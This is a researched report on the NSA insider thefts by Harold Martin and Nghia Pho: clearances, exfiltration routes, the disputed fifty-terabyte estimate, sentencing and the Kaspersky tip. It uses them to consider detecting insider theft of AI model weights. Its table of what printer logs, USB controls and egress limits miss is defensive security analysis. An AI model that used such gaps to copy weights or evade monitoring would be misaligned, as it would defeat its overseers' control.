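# Undetected bulk removal of NSA classified material by Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, and what it says about detecting theft of AI model weights

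## Classified networks, cleared insiders and model weights

Harold Martin and Nghia Pho worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems that carry classified information. Both took secret material home for years. Martin was a contractor who worked for at least seven private companies from December 1993 to August 2016, with assignments at a series of defense and intelligence agencies. Pho was an NSA employee who wrote software for the agency's hacking unit. Each man pleaded guilty to willful retention of national defense information, the US Espionage Act's term for closely held information whose disclosure could harm the country. Pho received 66 months in prison in September 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*), and Martin received nine years in July 2019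 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*).

Companies that build advanced AI face a similar difficulty. The files that hold their model weights are among their most valuable property, and some staff have to work with those files to do their jobs. Any of these people could become an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses authorized access. The NSA had decades of experience guarding secrets, supported by background checks and criminal law, and two insiders still carried material out of its buildings year after year. An AI company with fewer of those advantages has reason to ask whether it would do better.

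In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. Agencies added safeguards after these disclosures, but Pho kept removing material until March 2015, and Martin had a military document dated ten days before investigators searched his house in August 2016.

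### Clearances and the need to know

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. It does not by itself entitle anyone to open a particular document (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023). The three clearance levels match the harm that officials expect from disclosure. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which applied during most of Pho's removals and the later part of Martin's, tied Confidential to "damage" to national security, Secret to "serious damage" and Top Secret to "exceptionally grave damage". Some material is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), usually because it would reveal intelligence sources or methods. A person needs a separate approval for each SCI subject area. Martin and Pho both held Top Secret/SCI clearances.

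Under Obama's order, people may see classified information only after an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know, meaning they need the specific information to perform or assist with a lawful government task. An office can record a clearance or signature once and rely on it for years, but need to know changes with each document and assignment, so enforcing it on a large computer network depends on how well someone has set the permissions for each folder.

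The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), which argued for keeping Martin in jail, describes one of his documents, a Top Secret/SCI plan for operations against an enemy of the United States. A header in capital letters limited the plan to people with an absolute need to know. Martin had no direct part in the operation and, according to the prosecutors, no need to have the document. The header did not prevent him from getting it, whether he opened it on a network or picked up a paper copy.

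Wide access was also partly deliberate. Obama's order told agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who met the conditions for access. An intelligence analyst who cannot find a colleague's report may miss a threat, which can cause real harm, just as a theft can.

Contractors hold the same access as staff because they do the same kinds of work. When a company's employee needs classified information for a government contract, the company tells the agency it is working for, and the agency decides whether to begin a background investigation. The rest of the process is the same as for government employees, and federal officials make the final decision. Contractors also make up a substantial part of the cleared workforce. According to the Congressional Research Service, 711,404 government employees held Top Secret clearances at the end of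 fiscal year 2019, as did 672,656 people in a category made up of contractors and others whose status was unclear. With some exceptions, agencies must also accept a clearance that another agency has granted, although the Service found it hard to establish how often they do. A contractor could therefore work for many employers over a career, as Martin did.

Officials doing this kind of vetting weigh thirteen aspects of a person's life, including finances, drinking, foreign ties and past handling of protected information. While Martin and Pho were working, the rules required a new investigation of Top Secret holders at least once every five years; the government has since been moving to continuous automated record checks. Pho removed material for almost five years, so all of his thefts could have fallen between two reviews. Even a thorough review might have missed them, because secretly keeping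 documents at home doesn't create a debt, arrest or foreign bank account for an investigator to find.

The size of the cleared population also means that even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. About 1.36 million people held Top Secret clearances at the start of fiscal year 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. If an alarm wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each year, investigators would have to look into about 1,360 innocent people, along with perhaps a handful of thieves.

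### Secure rooms and separate networks

Obama's order forbade anyone to take classified information from official premises without authorization. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705*, a directive that binds the intelligence agencies, sets a stricter rule for SCI, restricting its storage, use and discussion to accredited rooms or buildings called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Phones and other personal electronics are a concern there because they can record or exchange data. The same office's *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* sets guidelines for controlling them because they may interact electrically or optically with the computers in the room.

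Those computers sit on classified networks, which agencies keep apart from the public internet, so a foreign hacker cannot simply connect to one from abroad. The separation does much less against an insider, who has a desk inside the facility and an account on the system. Obama's order required agencies to "prevent access by unauthorized persons", but that requirement would not have stopped Martin or Pho from logging in each morning. In the plea agreement, *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), Martin accepted that his job and clearance had given him access to the secure locations and computer systems, and his crime was taking material away from them.

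### Why hacking tools lose their value

From April 2006, Pho worked in Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that broke into foreign computers and networks to collect intelligence. Martin was once assigned there too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Nghia Hoang Pho* (2017), TAO also worked to prevent and respond to intrusions into Defense Department networks.

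A tool for breaking into computers usually depends on the target's ignorance. It may exploit an unrepaired software flaw or behave in a way that security products do not yet recognize. Once the target's defenders obtain a copy, they can study it, close the flaw and search their own machines for signs of earlier use. They can also use the tool against others. The damage is greater when an agency has used one technique against many targets. Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, wrote to Pho's judge that losing a single technique can endanger many separate opportunities to collect intelligence (National Security Agency, 2018).

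Rogers also explained why a tool can lose its value before anyone has proof that an adversary holds it. When the government loses control of classified material, it often has to treat the material as compromised. Rogers was writing to influence a criminal sentence, and the public cannot check the particular losses behind his letter. His reasoning is sound without them, because an agency that does not know whether its target has seen a tool must either risk using it or give it up.

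### Three ways out

Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of the place where it is meant to stay. Standards bodies define it more narrowly. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a software-security glossary entry, repeats the US government's definition, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The broader meaning suits these cases better because an employee may print a page for a good reason and commit the offense only when he walks out with it.

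Data can leave on paper, over a network or on removable media such as USB drives, external disks and optical discs. Investigators found evidence of the paper and removable media routes in Martin's possession. In a 2016 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice listed six bankers' boxes of paper, along with computers, external hard drives, discs and USB drives. His car contained a Top Secret email chain that he appeared to have printed from an official account.

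The evidence for a network route is weaker. Arguing that Martin was too dangerous to release, prosecutors told a judge that he had remote storage accounts, a cloud storage app on his phone and the skill to keep stolen files online. They were describing what he was able to do. In the later plea agreement, they promised not to charge him over government property in his electronic communications accounts. Some material had evidently reached those accounts, but the promise does not establish that it was classified or that it had traveled there from a classified network.

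Each route leaves its traces in a different place:

| Route | Monitoring that could see it | What that monitoring can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Printer and copier logs; bag searches at the exit | A print job with a plausible work reason; pages under a coat |
| Removable media | Software that logs or blocks copying to a drive; searches at the exit | Computers without the software; staff with an exemption; a drive small enough to hide |
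| Network | Sensors at the network's edge that record how much data leaves and where it goes | Slow or disguised transfers; anything a person carries out by hand |

Printer logs and copying records are part of user activity monitoring, which means recording and reviewing what each person does on a computer system. This monitoring can cover all three routes, at least until the data leaves the machine. An egress limit, which is a cap or alarm on how much data may leave a network in a given time, covers only the network route. Even a perfect egress limit at the NSA would not have detected Martin driving home with a box of documents.

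### Prevention, detection and discovery

Security staff can prevent a theft, detect it while it is under way, or discover it afterwards. Preventive measures include disabling USB ports and denying employees access to files outside their assignments. Detection means that a person or an alarm catches the copying or carrying in time to limit the loss. Later discovery may come from a tip, a search of someone's house or the appearance of stolen files in public. By then the owner can punish the thief and assess the damage, but cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

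The same equipment can serve any of these purposes, depending on how people use it. Software that refuses to copy a file to a USB drive prevents a theft. If the software permits the copy and an analyst reads the alert that afternoon, the agency has detected the theft. If nobody opens the log until after an arrest, the log only helps investigators reconstruct what happened. An organization with extensive monitoring can therefore still miss most thefts if nobody reviews the alerts in time.

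Detection also relies partly on colleagues. Martin's training included a passage on "the insider threat" that told employees to speak up if they believed someone was putting information in danger. That depends on a colleague noticing something unusual, and people routinely leave work with bags.

Time to discovery, the interval between the first unauthorized removal and the owner learning of it, is a rough measure of how badly prevention and detection have failed. It was close to two decades for Martin and about five years for Pho. The reasons are harder to find in the court papers. Prosecutors wrote in 2016 that Martin, as a trusted insider, had defeated "myriad, expensive controls", a phrase that doesn't specify which controls he faced or whether any of them raised an alarm that people ignored. To convict him, they had to prove that he possessed national defense information without authorization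 and willfully kept it, but they did not have to explain why nobody had caught him sooner.

### Model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which are stored as files. RAND, an American research institute, calls them "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its study of how to protect them from theft. The weights start out close to random, and during training a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. To answer a question, the finished model turns the text into numbers and combines those numbers with the weights in a long series of calculations. Most of the developer's spending on data, computing and research goes into finding weights that work well.

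A copy of the weight files contains the same numbers as the original, so it produces a model of the same ability. The thief still needs suitable computers and software to run the model, but does not have to train it. A stolen hacking tool can become useless once it is exposed, because the NSA's targets can repair the flaw it exploits. An AI company cannot make a similar repair to stop a stolen model from running on someone else's machines.

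Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because they are particular files that a company can keep in a few places and watch. RAND's later study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which are spread across source code, documents and people's heads. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of that knowledge. Nobody is going to carry a leading model out on paper, so removable media and the network are the routes that matter.

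Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so a company has to detect the copying itself or wait for a sign that someone else is running its model. A thief who uses the model in private may never give such a sign. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, has noted that a skilled intruder could copy the weights and leave without altering them, and that the theft might never be discovered. An insider would not have to break in.

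## What Harold Martin took and what the fifty-terabyte figure measures

Martin, too, had authorized access. The Navy gave him a Secret clearance during his active service from July 1988 to July 1992. It raised the clearance to Top Secret in August 1994, when he was a reservist and had already started work as a contractor. In an attachment to his plea agreement, Martin and the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) stipulated that he needed a clearance for every agency where his seven or more employers placed him. His clearances reached Top Secret/SCI "at various times", so his access probably widened and narrowed as he changed jobs.

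His employers included Computer Sciences Corporation, Tenacity Solutions and, from 2009, Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm where Snowden also worked. According to CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info*, Martin was at the NSA from 2012 to 2015. He spent part of that time in TAO. A former member of the unit remembered him doing support work, such as setting up accounts, rather than hacking. In 2015 he moved to a Pentagon acquisition office in Alexandria, Virginia, still as a Booz Allen contractor, and was working there when the FBI arrested him.

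According to the stipulated facts, Martin began stealing material in "approximately the late 1990s". Prosecutors and reporters have often rounded the period to twenty years, which is also the span of dates on the classified material, 1996 through 2016, that the U.S. Department of Justice described in its October 2016 detention filing. But a document's date shows only the earliest day Martin could have taken it. Four of the NSA documents in the case are dated from 1996 to 2008, before the NSA posting that CyberScoop describes. He may have had earlier assignments at the agency, or he may have taken old files years later.

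Many of the marked documents lay openly in his home office or in the back seat and trunk of his car. The house had no enclosed garage, and he routinely parked the car in the driveway. The Associated Press article *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* (Tucker and Kunzelman, 2019) also mentions a storage shed. Agents seized material on August 27, 2016 and again on August 31. The second seizure probably explains why the plea agreement gives August 31 as the end of Martin's possession, although he had been in custody since August 27.

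### The twenty charged documents

In February 2017 a grand jury indicted Martin on twenty counts, one for each of twenty documents, labeled A to T. Thirteen came from the NSA or concerned its work. Five came from US Cyber Command, the military command for operations on computer networks. One came from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and one from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

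The plea agreement describes each charged document in a line or two. Document N, the most recent, is a Cyber Command paper dated August 17, 2016, on US military capabilities, gaps in those capabilities, and details of specific operations. Three other Cyber Command papers are dated May 23, June 9 and August 12 of that year. Martin therefore took at least four of the charged documents in the fourteen weeks before his arrest, when he had already left the NSA.

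Some of the older papers would have kept their value for a long time. Document L is a user's guide to an NSA intelligence-gathering tool, and Document M describes the technical design of an NSA communications system. The satellite agency's paper, from August 2007, covers the launch of a collection satellite and a ground station whose existence the government did not acknowledge. The CIA document, from 2008, covers sources and methods for collecting intelligence on a foreign target. Document G deals with "extremely sensitive U.S. planning and operations" against terrorists. The wording suggests it is the plan with the need-to-know header that prosecutors described in 2016.

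Other items are more routine. Document I is a weekly NSA status summary from August 1996, and Document F is a daily operations briefing from February 2007. Agencies regularly produce papers like these and send them to many people. Their presence suggests that Martin was not taking only the most valuable secrets, although a reader would need to see the rest of the collection to be sure.

The twenty documents are a sample that prosecutors chose for a trial. The parties agreed that the stipulated facts left out some of the evidence, and other sources describe more sensitive material. Prosecutors disclosed in a court filing that Martin had the names of covert intelligence officers, according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive (2016). Pulse Uganda's *NSA Contractor Who Hoarded Secrets at Home Is Sentenced to Nine Years*, a reprint from the New York Times, reports that he also had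 closely guarded software from TAO. None of the twenty charged documents is a hacking tool, so the claim about software rests on reporting, not on anything Martin admitted in his plea.

### What the fifty terabytes counted

In the August 2016 complaint, investigators wrote only of "many terabytes" of information. Two months later, in the detention filing, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that agents had seized thousands of pages and dozens of computers and storage devices "containing, conservatively, fifty terabytes of information".

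Prosecutors explained that the authorities still had to review this information to establish its source, its classification level and how much of it was national defense information, though they expected that much of it was. At that stage, fifty terabytes was an estimate of all the data on the seized devices, regardless of content or source.

A computer specialist's home contains a lot of data that has nothing to do with his employer. Martin was studying for a doctorate in information security management, and prosecutors reported that he made extensive use of virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and it can take up tens of gigabytes even with no documents on it. Operating systems, films, photographs and backups also count toward the total. Fifty one-terabyte drives would be enough to reach fifty terabytes, and one terabyte was an ordinary size for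 an external drive in 2016. It is also unclear from the filing whether investigators measured the files or added up the capacity of the drives.

Prosecutors added a footnote to help the judge picture the amount, saying that one gigabyte can store approximately 10,000 pages of documents containing images and text. At that rate, fifty terabytes, or 50,000 gigabytes, would hold 500 million pages. The filing does not give that total, but it soon appeared in the press. International Business Times' *Ex-NSA contractor to face espionage charges* (2016) reported that the Justice Department claimed Martin had collected at least 500 million pages of government records. A week after the filing, The Washington Times (2016) wrote that he was accused of stealing "more than a half-billion pages of top-secret documents and records". Both articles treated a rough measure of storage space as a count of government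 pages, and The Washington Times also described those pages as top secret.

Converting gigabytes to pages is unreliable even for documents, and it is meaningless for software and virtual machines. The rate of 10,000 pages per gigabyte assumes that each page takes up 100 kilobytes, but a page of plain text needs only two or three, and a high-quality scan can need a thousand. A gigabyte could therefore hold about a thousand pages or several hundred thousand.

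A week later, prosecutors went further and called a "substantial portion" of the fifty terabytes "highly classified", in a filing that TribLive reported. They were trying to keep Martin in jail and gave no percentage, and it is hard to know how much of the review they could have finished in seven days.

When Martin was sentenced in July 2019, the government had had almost three years to examine the devices. Robert Hur, then the US attorney for Maryland, told Tucker and Kunzelman that officials had revised the estimate significantly downward. He gave no new number, and it is not clear what they had revised. They may have found less data on the devices than they first thought, or separated the government's files from Martin's own.

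No official count of the classified material is public. Neither the plea agreement nor the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the sentence, *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, gives a total. The announcement refers only to "a vast quantity". When Martin was sentenced, WRVO's *Ex-NSA Contractor Who Stole Top Secret Documents Is Sentenced To 9 Years* (2019), an NPR report, said that the later estimate was far lower than the old figure, but CyberScoop still wrote of up to fifty terabytes of classified documents.

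The theft was large despite this uncertainty. Even fifty gigabytes, a thousandth of the original figure, would come to half a million pages at the prosecutors' rate. A collection that would be enormous on paper can be barely noticeable on a hard drive. If each of the six bankers' boxes of paper held 2,500 sheets, all 15,000 sheets would take up only 1.5 gigabytes at the same rate.

### An average of 6.8 gigabytes a day

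The fifty-terabyte figure is still useful as an upper limit. If Martin had taken all 50,000 gigabytes from work at a steady pace over twenty years, or about 7,305 days, he would have removed roughly 6.8 gigabytes a day. Counting only working days, at 250 a year, gives 10 gigabytes a day. Using eighteen years instead of twenty, because he started in the late 1990s, raises the calendar-day figure from 6.8 to about 7.6 gigabytes.

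The real average must have been lower, because some of the data was surely his own and because officials later cut the estimate. Without a published count, the best anyone can do is try different amounts:

| If the material taken from work came to | Average per calendar day over 20 years | Pages a day at the prosecutors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 terabytes | 6.8 gigabytes | 68,000 |
| 5 terabytes | 680 megabytes | 6,800 |
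| 500 gigabytes | 68 megabytes | 680 |
| 50 gigabytes | 6.8 megabytes | 68 |

Only the top row uses a figure that officials published, and they have since withdrawn it. The other rows show how much the result changes with different figures. In the bottom row, Martin's daily average would be about the size of a few photographs.

The average also doesn't show how the rate of copying changed over time, as it surely did. In the late 1990s a recordable CD held about 0.7 gigabytes, so taking 6.8 gigabytes a day would have meant carrying out about ten full discs daily. By 2014 a cheap thumb drive could hold several days' worth. Files also got larger over those years, as did the drives he could store them on. If he did take terabytes, he probably took most of them in the second half of the period.

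His opportunities also changed as he moved between employers, agencies and levels of access, and he presumably found more to copy in some jobs than in others. The plea agreement gives dates for fifteen of the charged documents. Two are from before 2007, six from 2007 to 2009 and seven from 2014 or 2016. These dates don't look like a steady flow, but they are weak evidence about the whole collection, since prosecutors may have preferred recent papers.

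A single event could also account for a large share of the total. Copying a one-terabyte disk in an afternoon moves as much data as five months of copying at 6.8 gigabytes a day. The daily average is therefore a limit only on Martin's long-run pace, and he could have far exceeded it on any particular day.

### How the material left the buildings

Martin admitted to agents that he had regularly taken documents and digital files home over many years, and that he often carried the material in his car. The U.S. Department of Justice gave no more detail in the detention filing, and the stipulated facts of 2019 add only that he stole from "secure locations". Neither document shows how he got files off a classified computer, which devices he used, or whether a guard ever looked in his bag.

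The evidence about paper documents is better. South China Morning Post's *NSA contractor thought to have stolen classified material the old-fashioned way* reports that US officials believed Martin had walked out with hidden printouts. His public defender, James Wyda, told a judge in October 2016 that there was nothing sophisticated about how Martin had removed the information. In a January 2019 notice, prosecutors referred to eight digital documents among the twenty in the indictment, so the other twelve were presumably on paper.

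Martin probably removed the digital files on removable media, given the drives and discs that agents seized. But finding a file on a drive at his home does not establish that the same drive was ever plugged into a government computer. Prosecutors emphasized Martin's encryption and a tool for anonymous internet access, but these were found on his own equipment. They are evidence of how he could hide data at home and online, but offer little evidence of how he copied it at work.

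Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told ABC News that moving top-secret files from the NSA network to a thumb drive should have set off alarms but apparently had not. He spoke as an outsider, soon after the arrest.

A trial might have brought out the details, but there was none. In December 2018 the judge, Richard Bennett, barred prosecutors from using many of the statements Martin had made on the day of the search, because agents had questioned him without reading him his rights. In his plea agreement, Martin gave up his right to request records of the investigation under the Freedom of Information Act, and his lawyers had to return the evidence the government had shared with them. He also needs written permission to publish anything about his government work or the case, and he signed over to the United States any money he might earn from doing so.

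### Hoarding, study or a plan to pass secrets on

Martin said that he had taken the material for his own education. The Associated Press (2016) reported that at the detention hearing Wyda described him as a "voracious" learner who took documents home to become better at his job and got carried away. Wyda also called him a compulsive hoarder, and by the sentencing the defense had combined the two explanations. In a memorandum that CyberScoop obtained, the public defenders wrote that Martin had at first persuaded himself that the documents would help him work, and that the habit had grown into a hoarding disorder as his mental health declined. Wyda told the court that Martin had an autism spectrum disorder that had gone undiagnosed for years, and that the papers had come to represent his self-worth.

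The prosecutor, Zachary Myers, rejected the defense's hoarding explanation and called Martin's conduct stealing. He argued that Martin had collected only government documents and had kept them in a "logical" order. Bennett was also doubtful, remarking that Martin seemed well organized for a hoarder.

The argument from order is weaker than it sounds. To show how careless Martin was, the same prosecutors had stressed in 2016 that marked documents were lying about in his office and car. Both descriptions could be true if he sorted his digital files and left the paper in piles. A tidy collection may count against one psychiatric diagnosis, but it is not evidence that he meant to give the contents to anyone.

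Prosecutors cited other evidence for that more sinister interpretation when they argued against his release. Handwritten notes on the back of the printed email chain in his car described the NSA's classified computer infrastructure and explained very basic ideas about classified operations, as if for readers outside the intelligence agencies. Agents found ten guns at his house and a loaded pistol in the car, and the U.S. Department of Justice asked why a man who was merely studying would arm himself. He had communicated online in Russian and other languages and, two months before his arrest, had downloaded information about learning them.

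The notes are the most serious item on this list because they explain elementary concepts, which an insider would not need to explain to himself. Martin might have been drafting a lecture or part of his dissertation, but either would have exposed classified details to people without clearances. Prosecutors did not mention the notes in the stipulated facts, and nobody has publicly identified an intended reader. The guns and the language files are much weaker evidence, since many people own several guns or try to learn Russian.

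Investigators also found a letter among his digital files, apparently from 2007, addressed to government employees he worked with and signed "Hal". He called them "clowns" and complained that they had failed to let him help. He wrote that they were missing "most of the basics in security practice" while thinking they were the best, and that people he called "They" were already "inside the perimeter". He ended with something close to a threat, saying he would not bring his colleagues "into the light" unless they damaged his future. Prosecutors took the letter as a sign of hostility that made him dangerous, but did not claim that he had sent it. By 2007 he had been getting past his colleagues' security for most of a decade, and he seems to have kept taking documents for nine more years without exposing anybody.

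The explanation that he wanted to study the material is also doubtful. In the January 2019 notice, prosecutors reported finding no evidence that anyone had opened any of the eight charged digital documents on the computers they seized from him. Eight files are a tiny part of the collection, and he could have read them at work or on another machine. Still, the lack of such evidence fits better with someone who kept accumulating files than with someone who was working through them or selecting them for a buyer.

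### One count and nine years

Prosecutors first charged Martin in August 2016 with theft of government property and unauthorized removal or retention of classified material. The indictment replaced these charges with twenty counts under the Espionage Act, each with a maximum sentence of ten years.

The size of the collection became a legal question. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Response to Order Dated February 16, 2018* (2018), prosecutors took Martin's defense to be that he had stolen too much to know exactly what he had, and that no jury could therefore convict him of willfully keeping any particular document. The judge then handling the case had asked what would follow if Martin knew he had a pile of documents but did not know that a charged document was in it.

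Prosecutors answered with the example of a trained employee who carries home a box labeled "TOP SECRET" without looking inside. He knows that he may not keep the box, and they argued that this knowledge is enough. Otherwise, in their view, a thief could escape conviction by stealing too much to keep track of. They also cited the guards and other security measures as evidence of intent, because nobody could carry so much past them by accident. This argument works against Martin, but it is awkward for the agencies, because he had carried material past those measures for years.

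A guilty plea planned for January 2018 fell through. In March 2019, less than three months before the trial date, Martin pleaded guilty to count one. McFadden's *Compulsive hoarder pleads guilty to NSA thefts* identifies the document in that count as a top secret NSA leadership briefing from March 2014. Prosecutors agreed to drop the other nineteen counts at sentencing.

Both sides also agreed on nine years in prison. Federal sentencing guidelines give each offense a numbered level, and keeping Top Secret/SCI material put Martin at level 29. The parties added two levels because he had abused a position of trust and used special skills, then subtracted two because he accepted responsibility, which left him at 29. For a person with no criminal record, the range at that level is 87 to 108 months. Nine years is the top of that range and one year short of the legal maximum for a single count.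 Hur called it one of the longest sentences ever imposed in this type of case.

Bennett accepted the agreement on July 19, 2019. According to DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019), he acknowledged that there was no evidence that Martin had intended to forward classified information. Hur told the Associated Press (2019) that there was no evidence Martin had ever transmitted any to anyone. Prosecutors did not charge him over the cryptic Twitter messages that had led the FBI to his house. This lack of evidence does not rule out that someone else got at papers left in a car or a shed. Bennett said that people's lives had potentially been in danger.

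Martin's nine-year sentence counted from his arrest in August 2016. He served part of it at a federal prison hospital in Devens, Massachusetts, and left custody on May 24, 2024, about fifteen months early. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence, which would be enough to account for the early release. His three years of supervised release run until May 2027, unless a court has changed the term.

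## How Martin came to be found

The FBI discovered Martin's collection while it was investigating a different loss. On August 13, 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools online and offered to auction more. Agents suspected Martin was involved, obtained warrants and searched his home on August 27. They found material he had been taking for almost two decades.

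The fullest official account is the *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. Martin had asked Judge Bennett to exclude the evidence from the searches, arguing that the FBI had too little reason to carry them out. To rule on this, Bennett had to review what agents had told the court in August 2016. The public version is partly redacted.

### "Shelf life, three weeks"

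In a sworn statement, FBI agent Jeremy Bucalo described messages from the Twitter account @HAL_999999999. The user had asked for a meeting and written "shelf life, three weeks". Hours later, what appeared to be stolen government property went up on several file-sharing sites and on Twitter. Bucalo identified the user as Martin, who could have obtained such material.

A magistrate judge issued a warrant for the account's records on August 25. The FBI's request for a second warrant, covering Martin, his house and his car, included the same facts and a few more. The account had been opened with an email address associated with Martin, and his home internet connection had been used repeatedly to log in to it.

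Bennett conceded that the messages "could have had any number of innocuous meanings in another setting", but he upheld the warrants because of the timing and Martin's access. A search warrant requires only a "fair probability" that agents will find evidence of a crime, far less than a conviction requires. The court could therefore approve the search without deciding whether Martin had anything to do with the Shadow Brokers.

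### The tip from Kaspersky

The opinion redacts the name of whoever received the messages. In January 2019, Politico reported that the messages had gone to two researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company whose products the US government had by then banned from its networks as a spying risk. The table below combines the court's account with Politico's, as summarized in the Tom's Guide article *Kaspersky Helped NSA Catch Spyware Leaker (Report)*.

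| August 2016 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The user asks a researcher to arrange a conversation with "Yevgeny", apparently the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, and adds "shelf life, three weeks". The Shadow Brokers start posting about half an hour later. | Court opinion for the request, the quoted phrase and a gap of "hours"; Politico for the rest |
| 16 | The researcher, who had been on vacation, sees the messages and tries to reply, but the user blocks him. | Politico |
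| 18 | The user tells a second researcher that he is "still considering it" and refers to a Jason Bourne film and *Inception*. | Politico |
| 22 | A Kaspersky employee sends what the team has found to an acquaintance at the NSA. | Politico |
| 25 | The court issues the Twitter warrant. | Court opinion |
| 27 | The FBI searches Martin's home. | Court opinion |

Identifying Martin was apparently easy. The researchers found the same username on a personal ad with a photograph and a location, and they also found his LinkedIn profile. They gave the NSA his name and screenshots of the messages.

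This account depends on anonymous sources. Politico cited two, according to SiliconANGLE's *Kaspersky employees helped the NSA catch a data-stealing contractor* (2019). The Washington Post also cited two, in an article reprinted as Arkansas Online's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest*. They may have been the same two people, so the Post article is not necessarily independent confirmation. Kaspersky declined to discuss the case with the Associated Press. The AP's July 2019 story, published by SecurityWeek as *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up*, said it was still unclear how Martin had come to the FBI's attention.

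The court's opinion offers some support for Politico's account. Bucalo told the court about a public profile under the name hal999999999, with a picture that matched Martin's photo in Maryland's motor vehicle records. The researchers reportedly followed much the same trail. The New York Times also identified the recipients as Kaspersky employees, citing court records and interviews, in the article that Pulse Uganda reprinted. The tip probably happened roughly as Politico described it, although no official has publicly confirmed it.

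Until then, people had tended to credit the NSA with catching Martin. Stewart Baker, the agency's former general counsel, told Politico that "we all thought" renewed or heightened scrutiny had caught him, as quoted in *Russian Software Firm Labeled U.S. Security Threat Helped Capture NSA Contractor* (Reints, 2019). If the reporting is right, the discovery depended on Martin writing to strangers under a username he had used elsewhere, which a more careful thief would not have done. It also depended on the strangers looking him up out of curiosity, and on one of them knowing somebody at the NSA.

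### What the monitoring of his computer contributed

Monitoring of Martin's government computer did help the FBI establish that the @HAL_999999999 account was his. Bucalo told the court that it had shown him receiving notifications for the account. Nothing in the opinion indicates that the same monitoring had ever shown him copying or removing classified files.

Twitter notifications travel over the public internet, so the computer was almost certainly unclassified, perhaps one at the Pentagon office where Martin then worked. Monitoring it would reveal little about what he did on a classified system and nothing about a printout in his bag.

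The opinion also leaves out when the monitoring began. Agents may have searched records the office already kept on all its staff, in which case his employers held data about his computer use that nobody had a reason to examine before the tip. If agents instead started watching Martin only after the tip, the monitoring was part of a criminal investigation and could not have caught him earlier.

Martin kept taking documents during these weeks. The newest document in the charges is dated August 17, four days after the Shadow Brokers first appeared, so he must have taken it home between that date and the search. The NSA had good reason to be looking for insiders at the time.

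### The search and the suspicion behind it

Nine SWAT agents approached Martin outside his house at about 2:30 p.m. on August 27. They handcuffed him, set off a stun grenade inside the front door and secured the building. FBI agents then questioned him for about four hours and repeatedly accused him of lying. He explained in detail how he had taken the material home, but that explanation is not public.

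So much force makes more sense if the FBI thought Martin was the source of the Shadow Brokers' tools. *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, argued that agents had misread the messages and panicked, fearing that he would release more files. It also pointed out that Martin could not have been writing to the Shadow Brokers on Twitter, because they opened their account there only after posting the first files. Politico's report about Kaspersky appeared nine days after the post and fits the blog's argument. The blog inferred that agents panicked, but agents who took "three weeks" as a deadline would have expected something to happen by September 3.

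The government has never shown that Martin supplied the tools. Within weeks of his arrest, officials doubted that he had, according to *NSA suspect is a hoarder. But a leaker?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Star-Advertiser. The Shadow Brokers published more material on August 28, the day after the search, and continued while he was in jail. This is good evidence that he was not running the group, but its members could still have obtained files from him earlier. Investigators considered whether someone had hacked his home computers, which had minimal protection.

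Some informed people think Martin was a source of the Shadow Brokers' tools. In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sue Gordon, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence, and Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, described two incidents in which TAO employees took hacking tools home. They wrote that the Shadow Brokers eventually got some of the tools. emptywheel's *18 USC 793E in the Time of Shadow Brokers and Donald Trump* (2022) identifies the two employees as Pho and Martin. It calls the article the closest thing to on-the-record confirmation, but adds that nobody has explained how Martin's files would have reached the group.

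A half-hour gap between Martin's messages and the first posting would be a remarkable coincidence, and no one has publicly explained it. emptywheel had earlier suggested that somebody could have broken into his Twitter account. However, emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019) noted that his lawyer, James Wyda, appeared to accept at the July 2019 sentencing that Martin had written the messages. Wyda denied only that Martin had intended any transaction. When Bennett raised the timing, the prosecutor, Zachary Myers, agreed only that it was among the facts of the case, CyberScoop reported.

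The FBI therefore found Martin's theft by following a lead that may have been wrong. If the Shadow Brokers had begun posting a month later, Martin's messages would have looked like odd notes from a stranger, and Kaspersky's researchers might have ignored them.

### Drinking, debts and a lost contract

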